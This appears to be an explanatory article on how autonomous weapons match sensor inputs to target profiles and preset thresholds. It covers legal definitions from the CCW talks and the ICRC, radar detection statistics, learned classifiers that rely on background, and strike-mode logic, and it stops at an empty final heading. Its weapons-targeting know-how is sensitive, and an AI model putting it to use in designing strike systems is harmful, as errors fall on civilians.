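# Target signatures and preset thresholds in autonomous weapons: what happens when inputs deviate from the expected pattern

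## What are target signatures, target profiles and preset thresholds?

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, sound, weight or radar emissions. A mechanism or a computer compares the measurement with a stored description of a target, and the weapon strikes if the two match closely enough. People set the threshold for a match before the weapon is used. Landmines work this way, as do the radar-guided guns that defend warships against missiles and some of the munitions that circle over an area until they find a target.

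The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means apply force. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes this definition alongside several others in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses much the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that the strike is triggered by sensor information that fits a generalised description of a type of target. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human.

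States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. In November a treaty conference extended the talks by two years without opening negotiations on binding rules, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

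### Striking a place or striking a description

With most guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs, a person judges where the target is and directs force there at a particular time. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The weapon needs no description of its target, which may be a bridge, a tent or a patch of road. A person has still decided where and when force should fall, even if a shell drifts or the intelligence behind the coordinates turns out to be false.

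Other weapons strike whatever matches a target description within an area and period set by the commander. This lets armed forces hit targets whose position is unknown, react faster than a person could and maintain the threat of force over a long time. But the ICRC points out that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

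Two weapons can respond to the same kind of signal and differ in whether they select their own targets. The American HARM missile homes on the emissions of a radar that an operator has already picked out, so its sensor only improves its aim. The Israeli Harpy flies into a designated area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. Sari treats only Harpy as selecting its own target, but he adds that this classification can depend on how people use a weapon. A homing missile begins to resemble Harpy if its operator lets it attack any member of a class within a search area. The expert group drew a similar boundary. Its chair explained that a weapon falls outside the group's description if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have chosen only a general class of targets, according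 to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session.

### Sensor, analysis, force

Moyes finds one sequence common to all the competing definitions. A sensor produces data about the outside world, an analysis step tests the data against set conditions, and if the data meet them, the weapon applies force at a particular place and moment. The sequence runs within what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space, in which no person examines the sensor data before the strike. Sensing, analysis and force can each come from a different platform.

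In a pressure-activated landmine, the sensor is a plate, the analysis is a spring that gives way under enough weight, and the force is an explosion. The Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, follows the same sequence with radar and computers. Sari writes that it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input.

### Signature, profile and threshold in a landmine

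A target signature is the set of measurable traces an object gives off or reflects. A lorry's signature includes the heat of its engine, its noise, its outline, its radar reflection and its weight on the ground. A weapon can use only the traces its sensors pick up. A target profile is the full set of conditions, mostly sensor readings, under which the weapon applies force. A threshold is the preset value that a reading or a match score has to pass before the weapon acts.

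Moyes gives a common profile for an anti-personnel mine as a weight of more than about 10 kg, and for an anti-vehicle mine as more than about 150 kg. These figures are indicative, and models differ. In the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) mention 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines. Some mines have tripwires, for which the profile is a pull of a certain strength.

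Since the plate measures only weight, the target profile and the threshold are almost the same thing here. The anti-personnel mine's 10 kg threshold covers enemy soldiers, but also farmers, most children, goats and every kind of vehicle. The anti-vehicle mine's 150 kg threshold excludes goats and nearly everyone on foot, but still covers buses, tractors and cattle as well as tanks and army lorries. Everything in the anti-vehicle mine's profile is also in the anti-personnel mine's.

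Apart from the size of the charge, anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines differ in the threshold that sets them off. Diplomats have therefore argued over anti-vehicle mines with "sensitive fuzes". If the threshold is low enough, a person can set one off, which brings the mine close to the anti-personnel mines that a 1997 treaty bans.

When a sensor's readings have many components, the weapon has to combine them into a measure of how well they fit the profile, and the threshold applies to that measure. For example, Harpy's designers and operators assemble its library of radar signatures and set the confidence required for a match, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The weapon compares signals with the library after launch.

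### Why the match and the intention only overlap

Sensors can't directly measure whether something is an enemy soldier or a tank, so a target profile is always a proxy, built from traits that sensors can measure. Moyes says the weapon attacks the source of a certain pattern of sensor data. In the podcast with Minor and colleagues, he describes two translations, one from a human idea into a stored pattern and one from a real object into a pattern for comparison. Either translation can depart from the original intention.

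*T* is the set of things the user intends to strike, and *M* is the set of things that match the profile. The weapon strikes an intended target only when that target is in both sets. Something in *M* but not in *T* causes a false alarm, or false positive. Something in *T* but not in *M* is a missed target, or false negative. A cow that steps on an anti-personnel mine causes a false alarm, even though the mine has worked as designed.

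How far the two sets overlap depends partly on the profile. A weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, in Moyes's example, should match very little else. A weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines will match any lorry with a warm engine, even if the commander means to hit only armoured vehicles. The surroundings matter as much. Suppose an area holds three armoured vehicles and nine civilian lorries, and the weapon strikes once, with an equal chance of hitting each. It has a one in four chance of hitting an armoured vehicle. Without the lorries, the same weapon would be certain to hit an armoured vehicle.

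A very narrow target profile misses real targets whose readings deviate slightly from the pattern, and it suits few tasks. A crude one matches more people and objects that nobody wants to hit, so users have to control more strictly where the weapon is used, for instance by fencing a minefield. The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated encounters. If each encounter with a bystander carries a chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* independent encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance over a hundred encounters is about 63%.

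Some proposals add a second profile for things that should stop an attack, so that the system strikes *x* unless *y* is close by. The usual example of *y* is an ambulance. Moyes objects that this second profile is also a proxy. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible, so the system would fail to recognise some of them. He thinks the idea is more manageable when protected things can appear in only a few known forms, as with a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its line of fire.

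### Signatures in familiar weapons

| Weapon | What it senses | What counts as a match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Weight, or the pull on a wire | A force above a set value | Article 36 |
| Acoustic torpedo | Sound | The acoustic signature of a target | Article 36 |
| Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munition | Heat | A heat-shape like that of a vehicle | Article 36 |
| Radar-seeking munition (Harpy) | Radar emissions | A signature in a library of hostile air-defence systems | Lieber Institute |
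| Missile defence | Radar reflection and movement | A missile-like signature at a certain speed and in a certain direction | Minor and colleagues |
| Image-recognising munition (SPICE-250) | Electro-optical images | A likeness to target types learned before the strike | Lieber Institute |

Combining several conditions, as missile defences do, reduces unintended matches but does not eliminate them. Minor and colleagues note that such systems have struck civilian aircraft that also met the profile.

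### "Automatic" or "autonomous"?

The word "autonomous" suggests something more complex than a spring under a plate, and some governments have wanted to reserve it for sophisticated machines. They call simpler ones "automatic" and argue that these behave more predictably. Germany proposed limiting the definition to systems that assess a changing situation without pre-defined goals and reason about how to proceed. In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and has since softened the definition.

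Critics suspect political motives behind some definitions. Moyes writes that some states probably fear a broad definition would cover weapons they already own, and he points out that both labels describe weapons that go from sensing through analysis to applying force. Lundgren and Wood think the old British wording served a political aim. They also object to definitions that require learning during use. They argue that no state could test such a weapon properly or, therefore, lawfully field it, so the definition alone would settle the legal question. They direct this objection at a 2022 proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states. Their reading may be harsh, since changing an internal state is a weaker condition than learning and an ordinary tracking computer arguably meets it.

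Lundgren and Wood object that the broad view, taken literally, covers landmines, missile interceptors, combat dogs and chatbots that pick out people online and send them propaganda. They would keep a broad base definition, limit it to machines and add further terms for each purpose.

Mines are the hardest case to classify. The ICRC calls them unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but many in the expert group leave them out, partly because a CCW protocol already covers them. Sari argues that mines typically apply no discriminating criteria and merely react. Yet a 10 kg threshold is a criterion, though a poor one, and by his own account Harpy attacks any matching emission; the difference is that Harpy searches for its target. Mines belong with the other weapons in a discussion of inputs that deviate from the expected pattern, because they too strike whatever meets a profile. They also show the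 limits of the argument from predictability, because a mine's trigger is about as simple as a trigger can be, yet its user still cannot tell who will step on it.

The expert group chose to describe autonomous weapons by their capability. Its chair recorded in the United Nations session that the description does not depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them. The choice of verbs was also contested, because each function a weapon must perform unaided narrows the class. The September 2025 draft covered weapons that "select and engage" a target, and the absence of "identify" was among the most debated issues of that week's talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December, "identify" was back in the expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).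 In August 2026 the ICRC urged states not to narrow the description any further, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

With machine learning, software derives the target profile from examples of the target, rather than an engineer writing down its conditions. People may then be unable to tell which features trigger a match, and Moyes warns that whatever causes a false alarm may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

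## How does a weapon decide that what it senses matches a target?

A landmine only compares a weight with a limit, but a weapon that searches for targets makes several comparisons, because most of what its sensor records is noise, ground, sea or objects of no interest. Engineers have published a great deal on how this works for radar, especially synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite gathers along its path. This field, called automatic target recognition, also serves surveillance and human analysts.

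*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual sequence for recognising targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, proposed in 1993. Prescreening quickly scans the whole image and discards the parts that plainly hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and tries to separate targets from natural clutter. Classification extracts features from each patch still left and assigns it to a type, such as a particular model of airliner. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) explains that the work is done in stages because the images hold too much data to process in full.

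An object has to pass every stage to count as a match. If prescreening discards a camouflaged tank, no later stage can recover it. Lowering the first threshold makes such misses less likely but increases computing time, because the later stages have more objects to process.

### From raw signal to detection

A radar sends out a pulse and records what comes back. *Introduction to Radar Systems*, a set of MIT Lincoln Laboratory course slides, describes a receiver that samples the returning signal at regular intervals, each corresponding to a distance. Every sample contains noise, and a few may also contain an echo.

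A matched filter makes the echoes stand out from the noise. The processor slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the recorded signal, multiplies the two wherever they overlap and adds up the products. If the pulse is three samples long and each has a height of 1, the sum climbs from 1 to 2 to 3 as echo and copy line up, then falls again. Random noise doesn't match the pulse's shape, so its products partly cancel. The filter gives the highest possible ratio of peak signal to average noise.

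The processor then compares each value with a threshold. The false-alarm probability is the chance that noise alone exceeds it, and the detection probability is the chance that a sample with a real echo does. For a given threshold, a stronger echo raises the detection probability but does not change the false-alarm probability. Passing this threshold means only that something stands out from the noise.

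### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose the sensor produces a reading *x*. Let *p*₁(*x*) be how often targets produce that reading, and *p*₀(*x*) how often everything else does. The likelihood ratio is *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*). If a reading is twenty times as common among targets as among other objects, its ratio is 20. In a likelihood ratio test, a reading counts as a match when its ratio exceeds a threshold.

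One way to choose that threshold is to minimise the total number of errors. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Neyman-Pearson testing. Signal detection* (2018) shows that the threshold is then the probability of a non-target divided by the probability of a target. If one object in a hundred is a target, the threshold is 99. If a false alarm and a missed target are not equally bad, the designer multiplies the threshold by the weight given to a false alarm divided by the weight given to a miss.

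*Neyman-Pearson Detectors* (Nowak, 2011) calls the choice of costs subjective and points out that people often don't know the prior probabilities precisely. For radar, the probability that a target is present is rarely known at all, according to TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC*.

The Neyman-Pearson criterion, published in 1933, avoids both. The user sets the highest tolerable false-alarm probability and looks for the test that detects the most targets within that limit. This is again a likelihood ratio test, with the threshold set so that the false-alarm probability just reaches the limit. Each reading that the test accepts as a match adds to both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability, and the likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. The best test therefore accepts the readings with the highest ratios until it reaches the limit. Any other test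 with the same false-alarm probability accepts some readings with lower ratios instead, so it detects fewer targets.

This proof requires a full statistical description of both targets and non-targets. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) notes that when the echo strength or noise level is unknown, as it is in realistic cases, no single test is best for every possibility. A common substitute estimates the unknown values from the data twice, once assuming a target is present and once assuming it is not, and takes the ratio of the two best fits. It usually works well with plenty of data, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed model.

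Each threshold gives a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Moving the threshold only moves the weapon along its curve, so detections and false alarms rise or fall together. To get more detections for the same number of false alarms, designers need a better curve, which requires a better sensor, better features or more data.

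### Ten targets among a thousand objects

Suppose a weapon gives every object a score. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The area holds 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. With a threshold *t*, the false-alarm probability is *Q*(*t*) and the detection probability is *Q*(*t* − 3), where *Q*(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution above *z*.

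| Threshold | Targets matched, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Share of matches that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 66 | 12% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 23 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 6.9 | 6 | 53% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 98% |

A threshold of 2 gives about 8 correct matches and 23 false ones. Nearly three in four matches are wrong, even though the weapon wrongly accepts only 2.3% of non-targets, because there are 99 times as many non-targets as targets. A threshold of 3 gives about 5 correct matches and 1 false one, but the weapon then misses half the targets.

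The odds that a match is a real target equal the odds before the measurement multiplied by the ratio of the detection probability to the false-alarm probability. Here the odds before the measurement are 1 to 99. At a threshold of 2 the ratio is about 37, so the odds become 37 to 99, which means about 27% of matches are real targets. At a threshold of 3 the ratio is about 370, and the share rises to 79%. If targets were also ten times rarer, that would cancel the tenfold increase in the ratio and bring the share back to 27%.

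For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide. At a threshold of 2, the weapon classifies 97.6% of the objects correctly, but a device that never declared a match would classify 99% correctly.

In this example, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is e^(3*x* − 4.5), which always rises with *x*, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the ratio. If the user accepts a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and the weapon detects 75% of targets. If the limit is 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09 and the weapon detects 46%. The false-alarm and detection probabilities do not depend on how many targets there are. This makes the Neyman-Pearson criterion convenient, but when targets are rare, a weapon can meet its false-alarm limit and still be wrong in most of its strikes.

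### Thresholds that follow the background

A fixed threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only when the noise is as strong as the designer assumed. Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, a set of lecture slides, calculates the error for noise whose power follows an exponential distribution. If the average noise power is *k* times the assumed level, an intended false-alarm probability of α becomes α^(1/*k*). With twice the assumed noise power, an intended rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. A radar that tests a million points per scan would produce about a thousand false alarms per scan instead of one.

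Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection bases its threshold on measured noise instead of an assumed noise level. In the basic version that MIT Lincoln Laboratory teaches, the processor tests the radar return one cell at a time. It skips the "guard cells" on either side of the tested cell, in case the echo spills into them, and averages the power in the cells beyond. It then multiplies that average by a factor based on the tolerated false-alarm rate, and compares the power in the tested cell with the resulting threshold. The threshold therefore changes with the background, and is higher inside a rain cloud than over quiet ground.

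The method assumes that the neighbouring cells resemble the background of the cell under test. This fails at the edge of a rain cloud, where half the window lies in clear air. The average is then too low for the first rainy cells, which causes false alarms. One variant reduces these errors by averaging the cells before and after the tested one separately and using the larger figure. Another target inside the window also raises the average and can hide the one under test. The variant does not fix this. Zhou and colleagues add that window size is a compromise, since a large window may cover different kinds of terrain and a small one gives an erratic average. More elaborate versions fit special distributions to spiky clutter such as a rough sea, but no single distribution fits the abrupt changes at the edges of cities, in crowded harbours or across mountains.

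The name "constant false alarm rate" (CFAR) can mislead, because the method holds constant only the rate at which background is mistaken for a target. In stronger clutter the threshold rises, so the detection rate falls. The method also uses no description of the target, which is why the 2018 *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* classes it as an anomaly detector. A bus on an open field stands out as clearly as an armoured vehicle does. A CFAR detector that flags the bus is working as designed, even though the bus is a false alarm for the purposes of a strike. Only the later stages can reject the bus.

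### Fixed rules, templates and learned scores

Those stages start by extracting features, reducing the thousands of pixels in a patch to a smaller set of informative numbers. For radar images, Zhou and colleagues list brightness statistics, texture measures, outlines, and the positions and types of the strongest reflecting points. Designers have three main ways to make the weapon decide from these numbers whether the patch matches a target.

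The simplest method is to check what the weapon senses against a set of limits that an engineer wrote by hand. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) found that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software. For example, the Trophy system, which protects armoured vehicles, uses a rule about movement. It fires at an incoming munition if the computer calculates that the munition would hit the vehicle, according to the ICRC's expert meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

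*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the SMArt 155 artillery shell scans an area of about 150 metres' radius with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors. The shell checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without human confirmation only if two of the three match those of a target.

Requiring an object to meet two out of three criteria is also a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that each criterion accepts 90% of real targets and 10% of other objects, and that the three err independently. A weapon that requires all three would accept 73% of targets and 0.1% of other objects. Requiring any two raises these figures to 97% and 2.8%, and requiring only one raises them to 99.9% and 27%. Real criteria are unlikely to err independently, since a large steel lorry with a hot engine may meet several at once. If they don't,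 combining them protects less against false matches than this calculation implies.

People can read a hand-written rule and predict what will pass it, but the rule can't separate objects that give the same readings. Hinck and colleagues point out that armies use the same models of armoured vehicle, such as the Boxer and the M113, for combat units and medical teams, with only a painted emblem to tell them apart. If the sensors don't register the emblem, the likelihood ratio between the two vehicles is close to 1, and no threshold can reliably separate them. Hinck and colleagues doubt that predefined rules can cope with a battlefield, and suggest machine learning together with emblems that show up on radar and infrared. The emblems matter more, because a learning system can't use a difference its sensors don't record.

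Template matching replaces the written limits with stored examples. The weapon measures how similar the incoming pattern is to each entry in a library, then checks whether the best match is close enough. Harpy's library of radar emissions works this way, and the matched filter applies the same idea to a single pulse. When a match is wrong, engineers can look up which entry caused it. The difficulty is that the library needs many views of every target, because even a relatively small change in the viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, according to Zhou and colleagues.

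A neural network passes an image or signal through layers of adjustable weights to produce a score. During training, software compares the scores with the correct labels for thousands of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, without anyone specifying which features to use. This can greatly reduce false alarms. *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images*, a 2024 paper, compared a network with a conventional CFAR test on radar maps of distance and speed. It reports that, at the same detection rate of about 81%, 96% of the network's detections were real, compared with 3.5% for the conventional test.

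The drawback of the network is that its users have less control over error rates. Its output is not a statistical test and doesn't always vary smoothly, so a small change in the threshold may change the error rates abruptly or not at all. Unlike CFAR, learned detectors also offer no assurance that the false-alarm rate will stay constant when the background changes. Diskin and colleagues try to keep it constant by adding a penalty during training when the scores for target-free data are distributed differently across backgrounds. Users can then choose how much accuracy to trade for a steadier false-alarm rate.

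Templates and networks both need examples, but measured radar images of military vehicles are expensive, so developers simulate them. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. But a signature also depends on the radar and the target's surroundings, and models trained on simulated images tend to do worse on real ones. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) combined two simulators with different physical simplifications and reached almost 88% accuracy on real measurements.

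### What a learned score measures

Those measurements came from MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US government released in the 1990s. More than half of the research on recognising targets in SAR images still relies on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Networks trained on its real images now score about 99%. Liu and colleagues considered the test saturated and too tidy, with vehicles in the centre of the image on grassland. They collected a harder dataset, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes and from four elevation angles.

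A network can score well on MSTAR without seeing the vehicles, so the 99% is weak evidence that it recognises them. In November 2026, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image and trained and tested a network on the remaining strip of background. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer collection the figure was 63%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The ground around the vehicles differed enough from type to type for the network to tell them apart. Researchers had known of this flaw in MSTAR since about 2004, but the newer collection was meant to be free of it.

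Relying on the background makes a network less accurate when the scenery changes. A network that Shaya trained on two plain scenes and tested on three cluttered ones recognised 23% of the vehicles, and 31% when the surroundings were removed. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar (SAR) images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, although both scored 99% on complete MSTAR images.

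Shaya also found that accuracy fell as the gap between the viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training data widened. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A learned model therefore needs examples from closely spaced angles, much as a template library does.

These experiments have limits. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, Shaya used mainly one type of network, and the work doesn't show that any fielded weapon uses such a model. The result still undermines the common inference that if a model does well on a benchmark, a threshold on its score will control errors about vehicles. That holds only if the score depends on the vehicle, which a high benchmark result doesn't establish.

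### Why a network's score is not automatically a probability

Most classifiers finish with a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive scores that add up to 1. Softmax produces such scores from any outputs, so a score of 0.98 does not necessarily mean a 98% chance of being right. Suppose a network choosing between "tank" and "lorry" gives them raw outputs of 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into a score of 0.88 for the tank. If all the outputs were twice as large, that score would be 0.98. Each object would still get the same label, so the network would make the same mistakes with higher scores. Developers can adjust the scores to match how often the network is right, a step called calibration.

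Even a perfectly trained network gives the right probability only for the mix of objects it was trained on. Diskin and colleagues describe how designers who don't know the true proportions often assume convenient ones. Take the earlier example and suppose the training set was half targets and half non-targets. An object that scores exactly 2 has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so an ideal network would report a probability of 82%. In an area where one object in a hundred is a target, the true probability is 4%. For an object that scores exactly 3, the network would report 99% and the truth would be 48%. (The 79% in the table is higher because it covers every object above the threshold, including those far above it.)

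Softmax also divides the total among the classes the network was trained on, which don't include "something else" unless the designers add it. Shaya tested a related gap by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at a steep angle and images of 10 other types only at a shallow one. The network recognised 9% of the steep-angle images of those 10 types, compared with 22% when training included no steep-angle images of any of the 40 types. It labelled about 90% of the images of the 10 types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign of those vehicles. The published results give the network's choices but not its scores, so they don't show how many of these errors a strict threshold would have stopped.

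### Who sets the threshold

No calculation can determine how many missed targets are as bad as one false alarm. In the example, if both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 3.0. If a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss, the best threshold rises to 3.8, and the weapon matches about 2 of the 10 targets and raises one false alarm in every fourteen such searches. If a miss is ten times worse, the threshold drops to 2.3, and the weapon matches about 8 targets and raises about 12 false alarms. The choice also depends on the weapon's purpose. If a ship's defensive weapon misses an incoming missile, the missile can sink the ship, whereas little may be lost if a munition circling over an area doesn't attack a doubtful object.

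The designer chooses the sensors, the features and the type of model, which together determine the possible trade-offs between missed targets and false matches. A designer may also fix the threshold permanently, as with the spring in a mine. Testers can then examine the exact setting that soldiers will use, but the designer has to guess, perhaps years ahead, what the weapon will encounter and how serious each error will be.

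Whoever programs the mission knows more about the place. Harpy's operators, for example, could omit a type of radar from its library if civilians or neutral states in the region also use it, or require a closer match where there is a lot of other traffic. But every change alters the weapon's balance between missed targets and false matches, and testers may not have measured how it performs at the new setting. A planner who worries mostly about missed targets can also just as easily lower the threshold.

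Commanders often control when and where a weapon operates rather than the threshold it uses. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. According to a speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting, the commander decides when to activate it, supervises it and can switch it off. Its computer receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates the zones in which it may fire. Most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC surveyed in 2019 were similarly restricted to attacking objects, for limited periods, in places such as the sea or the area around a base.

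Restrictions of this kind change the odds that an object the weapon senses is a target. Suppose the commander in the example confines the weapon to a part of the area that holds the same 10 targets but only 90 other objects. A threshold of 2 now gives about 8 correct matches and 2 false ones, so 80% of the matches are right. A threshold of 3 achieved the same percentage over the whole area but found three fewer targets. However, the commander gives up any target outside the zone and has to know roughly what is inside it. The designer could use the Neyman-Pearson criterion to set a threshold without that knowledge, but working out how many of the weapon's matches will be right requires it.

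## What does a weapon do when the match is weak, lost or contradicted?

A weapon that searches for targets works in modes, such as searching, tracking and striking, and each mode has conditions for moving on to the next or going back. These conditions determine what the weapon does when a match is doubtful or disappears, so two weapons with the same sensor, target profile and threshold can behave very differently.

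| Mode | What the weapon does | Moves on when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans its assigned area | A reading stands out from the background | Keeps scanning until it reaches a time or fuel limit |
| Detect | Records where the reading came from | The object is inside the permitted area | Returns to search |
| Confirm | Compares the object with the target profile | The match passes the threshold | Looks again or returns to search |
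| Track | Follows the object and repeats the comparison | The match holds and the weapon is in position | Predicts the object's path for a short time, then returns to search |
| Strike | Fires, or flies into the object | The strike is complete | Aborts, if the match fails early enough |
| Abort | Breaks off the attack | The weapon is clear of the object | Ditches or self-destructs if it can't resume its search |

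Real weapons merge or skip some of these modes. The Harpy strikes as soon as it confirms a hostile radar, as Sari notes, so it has no separate tracking period. A weapon that chooses among several moving vehicles needs such a period, because time passes between the choice and the impact. Long-range missile defences track an incoming missile by radar for some time to improve the estimate of its path, as a speaker explained at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting.

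Some conditions do not depend on the target. Another speaker at the meeting described the MU90 torpedo, which does not operate above a certain depth, whatever its sonar detects.

### The jump at a threshold

A score can vary smoothly, but a weapon either strikes or doesn't. In the earlier example, non-targets score an average of 0, targets score an average of 3, and one object in a hundred is a target. With a threshold of 3, the weapon doesn't strike an object that scores 2.99 but strikes one that scores 3.01. The first has a 46.9% chance of being a target and the second has a 48.4% chance.

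Better sensors can't remove this jump, because any rule that turns a continuous score into a yes or a no must switch at some score. Designers can make the switch less drastic by adding a middle band. Suppose the weapon ignores scores below 2, strikes above 4, and looks again or alerts an operator in between. A tiny change in the score then can't turn "ignore" into "strike". It can still turn "look again" into "strike" at a score of 4, but an object with that score has a 95% chance of being a target. The middle band also delays the decision on the 68% of targets that fall within it.

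If an object's average score is exactly at the threshold, noise will push its score above the threshold on about half of the weapon's looks. Over five independent looks, the object has a 97% chance of passing at least once. A weapon that strikes at the first match will therefore almost certainly strike this object, even though the evidence is no stronger than it was at the start.

### How repeated looks add up

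The formula for repeated encounters with bystanders also applies to repeated looks. If each look has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent looks is again about 63%. After 300 looks it is 95%.

A weapon can take that many looks quickly. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can fly for nine hours, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). At one look a second, a rate chosen here only for illustration, it would take 32,400 looks in that time. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, the chance per look would have to be about one in three million.

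A weapon also looks at real targets repeatedly, which partly makes up for a strict threshold. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% over 100 looks, the weapon in the example needs a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per look. This means raising its threshold to about 3.7, at which it matches only 24% of targets on any one look. If each look gives an independent score, it will still match 93% of targets at least once in ten looks. It will probably fail to match a target that is visible for only one or two looks.

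These figures all depend on the looks being independent. Errors from electronic noise are often close to independent, but errors from resemblance are not. Suppose one lorry in a hundred has a shape that always matches the profile, and the others never match. A test on single images gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as if the errors were random. But looking at one lorry a hundred times leaves the risk of a false alarm at 1%, while looking at a hundred different lorries raises it to 63%. Testers need repeated images of the same objects to tell the two kinds of error apart.

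### Requiring several matches

The simplest remedy is to require more than one match before a strike. In the example, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detection on each look. The table compares different rules over five independent looks.

| Rule for striking | Chance of striking a non-target | Chance of striking a target |
|---|---|---|
| Any one match | 4.9% | 99.9% |
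| Any three matches | About 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| Three matches in a row | About 1 in 340,000 | 63% |
| Five matches in a row | 1 in 10 billion | 24% |

Requiring any three matches removes nearly all the random false alarms but misses about a tenth of the targets. Requiring three in a row misses many more targets, because a single bad reading restarts the count. If the weapon keeps looking, it needs five or six looks on average to strike a target, compared with one or two if a single match is enough.

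None of these rules prevents a strike on a lorry that always matches the target signature. If one non-target in a thousand matches every time, the chance of striking a non-target can't fall below one in a thousand, however many matches the rule requires. The very small numbers in the table therefore apply only to errors caused by noise. Looking from a different direction or with a different sensor helps more, provided that the new view isn't subject to the same error.

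A more flexible method, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, adds up the evidence instead of counting matches. After each look, the weapon adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total. It strikes if the total reaches an upper limit, rejects the object if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise looks again. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of striking a non-target and a 5% chance of rejecting a target, the limits are about 6.9 and −3.0.

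In the example, a score of *x* adds 3*x* − 4.5 to the total. A first score of 3 adds 4.5, which isn't enough for a strike. If the second score is 2.5, it adds another 3, and the total of 7.5 passes the upper limit. If the second score is 0.5, it subtracts 3, and the weapon looks again. For given error rates, this test needs the fewest looks on average. But it also assumes that the looks are independent, so a weapon that adds up ten nearly identical images of the same lorry counts the same mistake ten times.

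### Holding on to a match and giving it up

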